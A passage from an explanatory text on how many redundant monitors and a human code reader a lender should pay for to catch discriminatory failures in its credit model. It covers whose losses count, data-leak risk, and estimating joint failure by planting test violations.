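| Two monitors and the code reader | 0.44% | $44,000 | $60,000 | $104,000 |
| Three monitors and the code reader | 0.29% | $28,800 | $80,000 | $108,800 |

If the lender could use only monitors of the same kind, it should stop at three. With the code reader available, it does better to hire her and stop at two monitors.

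The number of monitors worth paying for depends on whose losses count. If only $1 million of the loss fell on the lender and it ignored the rest, a second monitor would save it $15,200 and cost $20,000, so the lender would stop at one. A regulator may therefore have to require more checks than a lender would choose.

The cost of a check should include the damage it can do. A monitor that needs ethnicity data could leak it. If a monitor had a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a leak that did $5 million of damage, that risk would add $10,000 to its cost. The third monitor would then cost $30,000 and save $30,400, so it would barely be worthwhile. False alarms also add to the cost, because staff have to investigate them.

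Checking the estimates in the formula could restart the regress, but an estimate needs further checking only if a plausible correction would change the decision. If the monitors missed 30 per cent of failures instead of 20, a lender that could use only monitors of the same kind would still stop at three. The chance of a joint failure matters more. If it were 1 per cent instead of 5, a third monitor would save $31,700 and the code reader only $24,800, so the monitor would become the better choice. The lender could estimate the chance of a joint failure by planting 200 violations. Three monitors would all miss about 12 if that chance were 5 per cent, and about 4 if it were 1 per cent.

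A lender that has reached the stopping point must still decide whether to use Z at all. Even the cheapest combination in the table leaves it with $104,000 in expected losses and checking costs. If the improvement in predictions from Z is worth less than that, the lender would do better to leave Z out, unless doing so creates a costly proxy effect.
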